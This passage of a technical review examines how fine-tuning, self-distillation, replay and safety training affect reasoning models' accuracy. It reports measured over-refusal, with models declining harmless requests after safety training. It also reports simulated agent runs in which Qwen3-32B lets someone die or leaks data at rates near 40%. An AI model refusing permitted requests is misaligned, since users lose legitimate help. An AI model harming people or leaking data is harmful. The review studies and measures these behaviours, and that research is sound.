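Length could matter because the tests capped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 40,000 tokens. When Huang and colleagues had the two models solve OJBench problems jointly through TESSY, the pair scored 11 points higher than gpt-oss-120b alone, with the same cap on both. With up to 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher than the pair. It evidently needs more than 40,000 tokens for many of these problems, so a student that copied its long traces could reach the cap before answering. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

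The style tokens may also affect how the model reasons. They include words such as "wait" and "but", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders. Because TESSY lets the student write these tokens, the student may still control when it checks its work or changes course. If so, it keeps its habits of checking as well as its phrasing, and TESSY's success supports a stronger version of the unfamiliar-reasoning explanation than the word "style" suggests.

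Huang and colleagues showed gpt-oss-120b a sample response from the student, Qwen3-8B, and asked it to write in the same style. The final answers looked much like Qwen3-8B's, but training the student on these responses still severely damaged it. The researchers suspect that a prompt can't control the style of a long reasoning trace.

TESSY's advantage over whole teacher traces also depended on the teacher. It was 1.1 points with a larger Qwen3 model, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 16.8 with gpt-oss-120b. Differences in vocabulary don't explain this well, because the word frequencies in DeepSeek-R1's and gpt-oss-120b's responses were about equally similar to those in Qwen3-8B's. The two teachers scored 0.846 and 0.849 on this measure of similarity, where 1 would be a perfect match.

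### Who writes the final answer

A final answer is usually much shorter than the trace before it, but which model wrote the answer mattered a great deal. The next table rearranges the results of Huang and colleagues and adds one more experiment, in which the teacher wrote the answer after a TESSY trace. Each cell gives the score on LiveCodeBench-Pro, then on OJBench. The original model scored 25.4 and 18.8.

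| Who wrote the trace | Student wrote the answer | Teacher wrote the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 26.1 / 18.3 (best of five) | 21.4 / 14.0 |
| Teacher | 24.4 / 12.5 | 22.1 / 8.7 |
| Both, through TESSY | 36.7 / 25.4 | 24.4 / 11.9 |

In every row, the student did worse when the teacher wrote the answer. When the trace came from TESSY, having the teacher write the answer erased the entire gain. On LiveCodeBench-V5, the student's own traces with the teacher's answers gave the lowest score, 35.3%, compared with 41.3% for text written entirely by the teacher.

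This conflicts with the idea that a reasoning model is safe as long as it trains only on another model's answers. Prasanna and colleagues found that such training did less harm when they switched reasoning off for training and back on for testing. The conflict is limited, though, because their tests were in mathematics. When Qwen3-8B was trained on its own traces and the teacher's answers, it kept its GPQA score and lost only about two problems across both AIME tests.

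An AIME answer is a single number, whereas a programming answer is a whole program, and the teacher's program may use a different method from the one the student's trace arrived at. Training on traces paired with such programs could teach the student to disregard its own reasoning when it writes code. Checking whether the damaged model's programs follow from its traces would test this.

De la Fuente and Conmy also trained Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning switched off, and training on GPT-4.1's rewrites still lowered its GPQA score by about 15 points. Its high original score suggests that they tested it with reasoning on. If so, training on another model's answers can damage reasoning outside programming too.

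### When the student has seen the answer

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, self-distillation made Qwen3-8B worse at programming and hurt its mathematics more than training on the teacher's text did. Its AIME 2025 score fell from 69.2% to 62.3%. The effect was larger in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose LiveCodeBench-V5 score fell from 34.7% to 19.8% after self-distillation but rose to 38.3% after training on the teacher's text.

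The student had read the teacher's answer before writing this data. When the student wrote without that hint and the teacher only picked the best of five responses, Qwen3-8B hardly changed, even after the same long training. The teacher's selection could explain some of the difference between the two datasets, but the hint is the more likely cause, because *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* found that solutions written with a hint express much less doubt and do far more damage than those written without one.

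Hints can still be useful when the alternative is training on someone else's text. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a student model attempt each of 48,000 mathematics problems ten times and kept one correct solution if there was one. If every attempt failed, the student was given the reference solution and tried to solve the problem again in its own words. They kept the reference solution only if those attempts failed too.

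Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 15.4% on five mathematics tests before training, 11.4% after training on the reference solutions and 19.1% after training on the mixture. About a third of the mixture came from hinted attempts. The model wasn't trained to reason at length, so it had less of that ability to lose.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how probable each kind of text was under Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On problems the model could solve alone, its own solutions had an average total log-probability of −83, compared with −184 for the reference solutions. On problems where it needed the hint, its own solutions averaged −259 and the reference solutions −281. These totals depend partly on length, but they suggest that text a model writes while it can see a solution can be almost as improbable as that solution when the model no longer sees it.

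### Training on old answers

Chen and colleagues found that training students on their own correct answers caused forgetting, sometimes more than training on a larger model's answers did. Hints can't explain this, because in their method, Self-SFT, the student writes five unhinted answers to each prompt before training and then trains on all the correct ones. Two of the tests of forgetting measure whether a model handles harmful requests safely, so not all of the loss was in reasoning.

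The selection may have made matters worse. With five attempts per problem, a student that solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time contributes, on average, 4.5 correct answers for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the easier problem gets nine times the weight in the data. Keeping at most one answer per problem, as Zhao and colleagues did, would reduce this imbalance.

At a learning rate of 0.0001, Self-SFT raised accuracy on the target task but caused severe forgetting. At 0.00001, it caused less forgetting, but accuracy never reached the same level, even after ten passes.

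Replacing the old answers helped more. In Iterative-SFT, the student writes a new set of answers before every pass. Chen and colleagues tried this with two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU. The students were about as accurate on the target task as those trained on a larger model's answers, or more accurate, and they forgot little or no more than students trained with reinforcement learning.

In the first pass, both methods train on answers generated by the original model. Unless the learning-rate schedules differed, the advantage of Iterative-SFT must come from later passes. Either training on the same answers again caused the harm, or training on fresh answers undid harm from the first pass. Plotting accuracy on other tasks within each pass would show which explanation is right.

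### Why unfiltered samples can also do harm

Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B respond to a broad set of chat prompts, without hints or filtering, and then trained the model on those responses. Its IFEval scores fell at every practical learning rate.

On average, this training should change nothing. If the student gives response y the probability p(y), the expected gradient of the log-probability on its own samples is

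Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. But a real batch never matches the average exactly. If the model begins half its responses with "Sure", a batch of 64 might easily contain 36 such responses instead of 32, and training on it makes "Sure" slightly more likely. Thinking Machines suggests that after enough of these accidents the old samples are off-policy and errors start to build up.

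That explanation omits that later batches should pull a drifting student back, because the expected loss on the original model's samples is lowest when the student matches the original. The student should end up fluctuating around the original, at a distance that depends on the learning rate and batch size. This fits Thinking Machines' observation that a falling learning rate stopped the decline from continuing indefinitely. Repeated passes over the same samples weaken the pull, because the student can also reduce its loss by memorising them.

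Prasanna and colleagues found that training students on the students' own ordinary chat answers did little or no harm to their mathematics, as with the self-written pirate talk. Thinking Machines reports its decline on IFEval and gives no mathematics scores for that experiment, so the two results may not conflict.

### Which conditions matter most

The table compares the experiments in which the student wrote all the text.

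| Experiment | Hint | Answers renewed | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, best of five | None | No | Rate 0.00005, up to 9 passes | Little change |
| Huang and colleagues, self-distillation | Teacher's answer | No | Same | Worse at programming and mathematics |
| Chen and colleagues, Self-SFT | None | No | Rate 0.0001 for small models and 0.000005 for larger ones, 2 passes | Severe forgetting |
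| Chen and colleagues, Iterative-SFT | None | Every pass | Several passes | Little forgetting |
| Thinking Machines | None | No | Every practical rate | Lower IFEval score |
| Prasanna and colleagues | None, or pirate instruction | No | LoRA | Little or no harm to mathematics |

The amount of training can't explain the pattern by itself. Qwen3-8B hardly changed after nine passes over its own unhinted responses, while two passes damaged the models that Chen and colleagues used. What a model trains on may matter more. Qwen3-8B trained on full reasoning traces and was tested on tasks that required the same kind of reasoning. The other models were ordinary chat models trained on one narrow task and tested on others.

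Even gentle training on a model's own answers has unpredictable effects. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) describes training a model on a selection of its own answers for a single pass, using LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00002. The results varied, and accuracy improved mainly on MATH-500, where the answers the model gave high probability also tended to be correct.

For a reasoning model, hints are the first concern, because two separate comparisons using the same student's text suggest that they cause problems. The evidence about old answers comes from chat models, and nobody has compared Self-SFT with Iterative-SFT on a model that writes a reasoning trace.

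### Correcting the student as it writes

Self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT, uses on-policy self-distillation to learn from an expert's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues describe it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The student writes a response to each question x, and the teacher, a copy of the student that has also read the expert's answer c, scores it token by token. Training reduces

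KL(student given x ‖ teacher given x and c).

In practice, the opposite direction of the divergence worked better. The student writes a new response at every step, so it always trains on fresh text. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's recent weights. Keeping the teacher frozen held back learning, while giving it the student's latest weights made training unstable.

The method works only if the model makes good use of an example. On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when shown the expert answer. With the answer shown, it was also only 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers. On the distance view, the model shown the answer is therefore safer to learn from than the fine-tuned one.

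Shenfeld and colleagues taught this model tool use, chemistry and medicine, both separately and in sequence. SDFT gave higher accuracy on the new tasks than ordinary SFT, without significant losses on six general benchmarks. In the sequential training, the model kept its earlier skills with SDFT, but with SFT it lost each skill as it moved on to the next.

On tool use, training on responses the same teacher had written in advance beat ordinary SFT but did worse than SDFT. The teacher had seen the answer both there and in SDFT, so SDFT's advantage came from letting the student write the text.

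The main result for reasoning models comes from Olmo-3-7B-Think. SFT on answers without reasoning traces lowered its medical accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it from 31.2% to 43.7%. Responses became 29% shorter with SFT but only 9% shorter with SDFT. The student could keep reasoning at length because it trained on its own reasoning.

Kaur and colleagues used a very similar method, which made models worse at mathematics, but mainly when the teacher was given full worked solutions. The medical examples had no reasoning traces, so they were closer to the case where the teacher was given only the final answer, which did less harm. Olmo-3-7B-Think also got only slightly worse in Kaur and colleagues' experiments.

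Shenfeld and colleagues report only medical accuracy and response length for Olmo, so its mathematical ability may have declined undetected. The gains they report may also fail to generalize. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* retested two closely related methods on Qwen3 and Olmo models and found that their gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. It attributes the gains largely to overfitting, or to the transfer of reasoning the model could already do.

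SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It also needs a fairly capable model. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but four points better with the 7-billion model and seven points better with the 14-billion model. The student sometimes picks up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...". Shenfeld and colleagues suppress these by masking the first few tokens of each response. They also found it hard to use SDFT for changes as large as teaching a chat model to write reasoning traces.

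## What safety fine-tuning has cost reasoning models

Researchers have measured the side effects of safety training more often than those of any other kind of narrow fine-tuning. A developer takes a finished reasoning model and trains it to refuse about a thousand harmful requests, wanting its other behavior to stay the same. The training examples contain no competition mathematics, so any change in how well the model does mathematics is a side effect.

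### A price in accuracy

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this side effect in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen chat model, and fully fine-tuned two copies, each for five passes over 1,000 examples. One copy trained on DirectRefusal, their own dataset, in which every trace is the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other trained on part of SafeChain, in which a DeepSeek model reasons about each harmful request for several paragraphs before answering. To test safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection and had a classifier judge the answers. The table gives percentages.

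| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Learning to reason had made the model much less safe. Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, while fine-tuning on SafeChain halved them and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Huang and colleagues concluded that there is a tradeoff between safety and reasoning.

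Some of their own results don't look like a trade of reasoning ability for safety. After DirectRefusal, the model scored 16 points lower on MATH-500 than the chat model it was built from. Skipped reasoning can't explain a fall that large, as was also true of AWS's Nova model. They also trained LIMO-32B, another reasoning model built from the same chat model, on SafeChain. It then got 16 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions right, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

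A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, answered only two fewer GPQA questions correctly after the same training. SafeChain's text came from a related model, so Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less harm when it resembles what the model being trained would write. But this model also became only slightly safer, with its share of harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### Rewriting refusals in the student's own words

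Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned this guess into a method in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same series, on three datasets of about 1,000 examples each: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. In STAR-1, DeepSeek-R1 reasons for four to eight paragraphs about which safety policy applies and then answers in a few sentences. Each R1-ACT trace contains a restatement of the request, a judgment of whether it is harmful and a decision about what to do. For the 859 harmful requests in R1-ACT, the trace ends with a stock sentence and the final answer is blank.

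Their remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, has s1.1-7B rewrite each dataset before training on it. The model is prompted to restate each trace in its own words, then each answer. A rewrite fails if it exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains phrases about the task, such as "let me rewrite". The original text replaces any failed rewrite, so the final dataset can still contain some of the other model's writing.

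The next table gives percentages. Reasoning is the average score on GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Safety is the average share of safe responses on three sets of harmful requests, one of which contains jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

| Training data | MATH-500 | Reasoning | Safety | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
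| None (s1.1-7B) | 81.4 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 10.2 | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 65.6 | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1 | 54.3 | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 64.4 | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT | 20.0 | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 59.0 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

Rewriting recovered 30 points of reasoning accuracy for DirectRefusal, 21 for R1-ACT and 3 for STAR-1, with little change in the safety average. The method also worked on s1.1-32B, where average reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with DirectRefusal but only to 60.1% with the rewritten version. However, both models trained on R1-ACT still gave harmful answers to 40% of the BeaverTails questions, a failure not visible in the safety average.

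### What the rewriting changed

Xie and colleagues take these results as evidence that the gap between the data and the student's own way of writing causes most of the damage. But in one of their examples, the rewriting only changed "I should not answer this question!" to "For safety, I must not answer this question." It is hard to see how that brings the text much closer to the way s1.1-7B solves mathematics problems.

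Rewriting each trace separately probably also adds some variety, which makes one universal opening harder to learn. In the original DirectRefusal, all 1,000 traces are identical, so the student can learn to produce that sentence regardless of the prompt, much as other students learned to produce an empty reasoning block. This effect would explain why STAR-1 gained so little, since its traces were already varied. R1-ACT, which has stock sentences, gained a lot. Its blank answers can't account for most of its damage, because the rewritten version kept them.

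Xie and colleagues found that MATH-500 responses from before and after training on DirectRefusal shared few words. They attribute this to the trained models repeating safety templates from the training data. If so, some of the lost accuracy came from models declining to solve mathematics problems. The models also became far too cautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous. On XSTest, which includes such requests, s1.1-7B complied every time before training and only about half the time after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1.

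Having a different model paraphrase DirectRefusal would separate the effect of varied traces from the effect of authorship, because the traces would vary but would not be in the student's own words. De la Fuente and Conmy's comparison of rewriters suggests that authorship would still matter somewhat. Even when the three datasets were in the student's own words, training on them lowered scores by 9 to 16 points.

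### Similar outputs and accurate outputs

To link the damage to distance more directly, Xie and colleagues varied the data in two ways and measured how closely the trained model's MATH-500 responses resembled the original model's. Increasing the number of unmodified DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600 made the responses less similar, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then fixed the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from 0% to 100%. The responses became more similar, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

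In the second test, accuracy rose with the share of rewritten examples, which is good evidence that rewriting helps but much weaker evidence about why. A model that used to solve most of these problems and now refuses them will give responses that are both wrong and different from its earlier ones, whatever made it refuse. Measuring similarity on the same kind of problem as accuracy therefore almost guarantees that the two fall together.

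Both tests also include a condition with 600 unmodified examples, but the result is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. Results differ even more between papers. *Safety Tax* and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five passes at the same learning rate, but *Safety Tax* reports 48.8% on MATH-500 afterwards and Xie and colleagues report 74.4%. Differences of a few points, such as the gain from rewriting STAR-1, therefore deserve little weight without repeated runs.

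### Answers cut off at 5,000 tokens

Xie and colleagues limited each model's combined trace and answer to 5,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, half the 57.4% scored by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Reasoning training is unlikely to have destroyed that much knowledge, so s1.1-7B probably ran out of tokens before answering many of the questions. On AIME 2024, s1.1-32B scored 26.7% in Xie and colleagues' tests and 40.0% in *Safety Tax*, a difference of only four problems.

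The token limit could distort the tax in either direction. It lowers the original model's score, which makes the tax look smaller. But if safety training led a model to ramble, the limit would make the tax look larger, and rewritten data could appear to protect reasoning simply by keeping responses short. The same tests also gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 19.2% on MATH-500 and 60.4% on GSM8K, a wide gap that suggests the scorer failed to read some correct answers. The collapse from 81.4% to 10.2% on MATH-500 is too large for these problems to fully explain, but the exact size of the tax is uncertain.

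### Ten examples are enough to teach refusal

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on just ten examples from each dataset. The safety average rose from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. Ten examples can't teach a model what makes thousands of different requests dangerous, so the model must already have learned this, and the fine-tuning only had to make it act on what it had learned.

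The other 990 examples add little safety and may cause most of the loss in reasoning accuracy. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples of DirectRefusal raised the safety average by about 10 points, while going from 100 to 600 lowered accuracy by 40 points. Xie and colleagues don't report reasoning scores for the ten-example models, so nobody knows how much of the loss they avoided.

Fine-tuning on a very small dataset can leave a model less willing to answer harmless requests than fine-tuning on the full dataset. After training on ten examples from STAR-1, the model complied with only 30% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 49% after training on the full dataset. For R1-ACT, the figures were 44% and 81%. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, whereas the full dataset includes 100 harmless ones, which give the model examples of when to comply.

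### One dataset, several prices

STAR-1 has become a standard comparison, so its effect on reasoning accuracy has been measured in several models. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) all report results for models trained on STAR-1 alongside results for their own methods. The table shows average reasoning accuracy before and after training on STAR-1. The papers used different benchmarks, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

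| Experiment | Student | Before | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 40.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5 | 61.5 |
| Lee and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.2 | 68.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 65.0 |

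A 17-point loss is clearly not typical. The s1.1 models may be unusually fragile because they learned to reason at length from only about 1,000 traces. A thousand safety examples is as much data as their reasoning training used. This can't be the whole explanation, since DirectRefusal also lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's GPQA score by 15 points in *Safety Tax*.

Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA, which may be why Qwen3-1.7B lost nothing in their experiment. DirectRefusal also did much less damage with LoRA. Qwen3-4B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-8B lost none, though Qwen3-0.6B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 4 to 5. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's success with rank-1 LoRA on similar refusals fits this pattern.

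Their Qwen3-1.7B results also fit poorly with the idea that unfamiliar text causes the damage. STAR-1's text had a perplexity of 7.35 under that model, compared with 1.55 for safety data the model had generated itself. Yet the model averaged 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after training on its own data. Another of their experiments supports the idea. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on safety data generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. That model is about the same size as Qwen3-1.7B but considerably worse at reasoning, so Qwen3-1.7B may have picked up its weaknesses as well as its style.

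DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B also reasoned less accurately when Lee and colleagues removed the traces from its self-written refusals but kept them for harmless requests. Its reasoning accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 67.6% when the refusals had traces, and it became less safe.

### Rewards instead of written refusals

*Safety Tax* tested only supervised fine-tuning. *SAVeR²* briefly fine-tunes a model on responses to 100 STAR-1 prompts, then trains it with reinforcement learning on its own attempts. The rewards come from GPT-4o, which grades whether the trace assesses the request's safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers something useful. These rewards are another model's judgments, although the paper calls them verifiable. Human graders agreed with them 90% to 94% of the time.

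The method also trains on mathematics, programming and general questions, and it adjusts any safety update that would work against them. Let gₛ be the gradient for safety and gᵣ the gradient for reasoning. If gₛ · gᵣ is negative, the two conflict, and the method replaces gₛ with

gₛ − (gₛ · gᵣ / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ.

If gᵣ is (1, 0) and gₛ is (−0.6, 0.8), the result is (0, 0.8), which removes the part that opposed reasoning and leaves the rest unchanged. This removes the conflict only for very small steps and only on the kinds of reasoning task in the training mix.

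The next table shows average reasoning accuracy for three Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The middle column gives their accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO and a single reward for safety.

| Student | Original | GRPO, safety reward only | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

The 7B model's safety average rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its reasoning average fell by 0.7 points. But its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, or ten of 166 problems, and small gains on three other tests offset a little under half of that drop in the average. Practice on reasoning tasks could have masked losses in the other scores too. A fair control would give the model the same practice without the safety training. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose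 MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. They report no mathematics or programming results for it, and MMLU is a poor measure of whether a model still reasons well.

The middle column shows that learning from its own attempts doesn't fully protect a model's mathematical ability. A reward for safety alone doesn't train the model to keep that ability. Liu and colleagues found similar losses of 0.9 to 2.8 points from GRPO.

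### Safety itself or the way models learn it

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that comes closest to settling what causes the safety tax. They fully fine-tuned five Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods with prompts drawn only from SafeChain. The first method trained the student model on responses from a larger DeepSeek model. The second trained it on responses it had written in advance while instructed to refuse harmful requests. The third, called OPSA, used on-policy self-distillation with a frozen teacher that could see a safety instruction.

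Averaged over the five models, reasoning accuracy fell from 68.3% to 63.8% after training on the larger model's responses, 64.8% with the student's own stored responses and 67.9% with OPSA. OPSA also gave every model its best overall safety score. The safest models therefore lost the least accuracy on average, the opposite of what we would expect if refusing harmful requests used up reasoning ability. Using responses the student had written in advance, instead of the larger model's, reduced the loss by only one point, and switching to on-policy training reduced it by three more. These averages depend considerably on HumanEval, where OPSA beat stored responses by 8.7 points and each model had one attempt per problem.

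OPSA's teacher is given extra information, as were the teachers that damaged mathematical reasoning in Kaur and colleagues' experiments. OPSA may avoid that damage because its teacher's extra information is an instruction to refuse, which doesn't reveal how to solve a problem and so doesn't teach the student to skip its working. The instruction does change the teacher's wording, though, and Liu and colleagues found that most of the tokens where teacher and student disagreed strongly were unrelated to safety. They trained only on tokens where the teacher was more cautious, for example where it preferred "Wait" and the student would have continued with "The". For Qwen3-1.7B, this left about 7 tokens per response, compared with about 650 for the same method without their changes. Safety rose from 54.4% to 91.2%, while reasoning accuracy fell from 62.8% to 61.7%, which is within the noise of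 their three test runs.

Most of the reasoning loss comes from how developers make the safety data and train on it. Models have reached safety scores above 90% with reasoning losses ranging from nothing to 39 points, and the change that produces a refusal can be confined to a few tokens. Over-refusal is harder to separate from safety. Even with harmless requests added to its training, the 7B *SAVeR²* model refused 22% of harmless test prompts, up from 5% for the original. Liu and colleagues' method raised the same original model's refusal rate from 1.4% to 14.6% on an easier set. All of these methods shift the line a model draws between harmful and harmless requests, so it refuses more of both.

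## How to patch a deployed reasoning model and check the result

Refusals are fairly easy to teach. De la Fuente and Conmy tried a harder patch on Qwen3-32B, which had to change how the model behaves as an agent. They measured the patch's effects on behaviour and reasoning, tried several ways to limit the damage, and checked whether this kind of patch survives later training.

### A patch that cost 22 points

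The patch copies one by Chloe Li and colleagues. Claude Opus wrote 9,963 examples, each with a reasoning trace and an answer. They approach a range of questions through a philosophy of impermanence and are meant to make the model less self-interested. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the patch in 600 simulated runs. In half of them the model could let someone die, and in the other half it could leak data. The harmful rate is the average of the rates in these two scenarios.

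Fine-tuning with LoRA for one pass through the Opus examples cut the harmful rate from 40–46%, depending on the batch, to about 2%. But it also cut the GPQA Diamond score from about 70% to 48.0%.

They then added replay, general examples unrelated to the new behaviour. Qwen3-32B had answered 2,956 everyday requests with its own long reasoning, and the team mixed these answers with the Opus examples from the start, as 23% of the data. Over three random seeds, the GPQA score averaged 68.7% and the harmful rate 4.0%. Replay recovered 20.7 of the 22 lost GPQA points, or about 94%. The remaining gap is equivalent to fewer than three of the test's 198 questions.

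The table compares this with other versions of the patch, in percentages.

| Training | GPQA | Let someone die | Leaked data | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40–46 | 40–45 | 40–46 |
| Opus examples | 48.0 | 5.3 | 0–0.7 | 2–3 |
| Opus examples with own replay mixed in | 68.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Opus examples, then own replay | 71.2 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 41.0 |
| Opus examples, 5% of tokens masked | 63.3 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
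| Mixed replay and masking | 65.7 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Philosophical answers written by Qwen3-32B | 60.6 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.1 |

Mixed replay beat the last row on both measures with every seed, so a developer may be able to keep using a stronger teacher and still protect the student's reasoning. In a single run with full fine-tuning, replay raised the GPQA score from 50.5% to 65.2% and the share of questions with a final answer from about 71% to 96%. But the harmful rate also rose, from 1.3% to 4.8%, so replay weakened the patch slightly.

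### When to add replay, and who should write it

Replay works much like a KL penalty, because the patched model's average loss on text the original model wrote is lowest when the two models match. They start out identical, so replay has almost no effect at first. As the Opus examples move the patched model away from the original, replay pulls it back, but mainly on the everyday requests that replay covers, so the Opus examples can still change its behavior on other requests.

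On this account, replay should be risky after the patch, because nothing then opposes the pull towards the original model, including its fault. When de la Fuente and Conmy added replay afterwards, GPQA accuracy recovered, but the harmful rate returned to 41.0%, about where it had started. The reversal was large, but its exact size is uncertain because the result comes from an older, separate run and the paper gives the rate of letting someone die as 35% in one place and 48% in another.

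Training on fewer of the model's own answers may avoid the problem. In *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT*, about 320 of these answers worked best and brought back little of the fault. The replay set in the Qwen3-32B experiment was about nine times as large.

The same account explains why the student has to write the replay. Replay written by Claude Sonnet pulls the student towards Sonnet and does nothing to preserve the student's own reasoning. With Sonnet's replay, the student scored 38.9% on GPQA and finished 52.5% of the questions, compared with 71.7% and 99.0% with its own replay. The harmful rate was between 1% and 2% either way, so checking that rate alone would have missed the difference. De la Fuente and Conmy tried replay from only one other model, so a different model's replay might do better.

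Masking needs fewer resources than the alternative. Masking the most surprising 5% of the Opus tokens recovered about 15 of the 22 lost points with LoRA, but only about 6 points with full fine-tuning.

Combining masking with replay left the harmful rate at 14.0%, more than three times the rate with either remedy alone. The surprising tokens may contain much of what the model needs to learn from Opus, so masking them weakens the patch while replay also counteracts it. This explanation is a guess, but the result is a good reason to test any combination of remedies before using it.

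### Later training can undo the patch

A deployed model often gets more training after a patch. De la Fuente and Conmy tested the effect of this on two versions of Qwen3-32B that Chloe Li and colleagues had released. One had been trained only on examples of the desired behaviour, while the other had first been trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy, a stage called midtraining. Both were then trained on harmless general requests, using the student's own reasoning.

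At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement in behaviour, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. For example, if a patch had cut the harmful rate from 43% to 10%, losing 88% of that improvement would raise the rate to 39%, and losing 39% of it would raise the rate to 23%. GPQA accuracy recovered during the same training, so a developer tracking only capability would have seen the model improve. Each curve comes from one seed, so the direction is more reliable than the exact percentages.

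Further comparisons suggest that the method of later training matters too. Continuing to train the same LoRA adapter eroded the behaviour more than either merging the adapter into the weights and starting a new one or switching to full fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Patches made with LoRA and with full fine-tuning survived about equally well. The behaviour also lasted longer when the original patch had included the student's own replay. Most of these comparisons also used a single seed.

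### Refreshing the replay between patches

A developer who patches a model repeatedly has to decide which version should generate the replay data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the latest version. After each round of training, the model answers prompts from earlier tasks, and the highest-scoring answers go into the next round of ordinary SFT. The score is either the task's own metric or the model's average log-probability per token, which can be computed without reference answers.

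Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on eight tasks in a row, including classifying texts, summarising meetings and completing code. Each task had 5,000 examples, so a replay budget of 1% meant about 50 examples per round. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at that budget.

| Replay | Final accuracy | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | −13.9 |
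| Stored reference answers | 62.6 | −4.3 |
| Own answers, ranked by the task's metric | 65.5 | −2.3 |
| Own answers, ranked by confidence | 65.1 | −2.1 |

With a 10% budget, the model's own best answers lost most of their advantage over reference answers. They gave a final accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 66.1% for reference answers, but still caused less forgetting.

The quality of the replayed answers matters as well as who wrote them. At the 10% budget, replaying the model's lowest-scoring answers caused more forgetting than replaying reference answers (−3.5 points against −1.4). Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model assigning those answers low probability, but the answers were presumably also wrong more often, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

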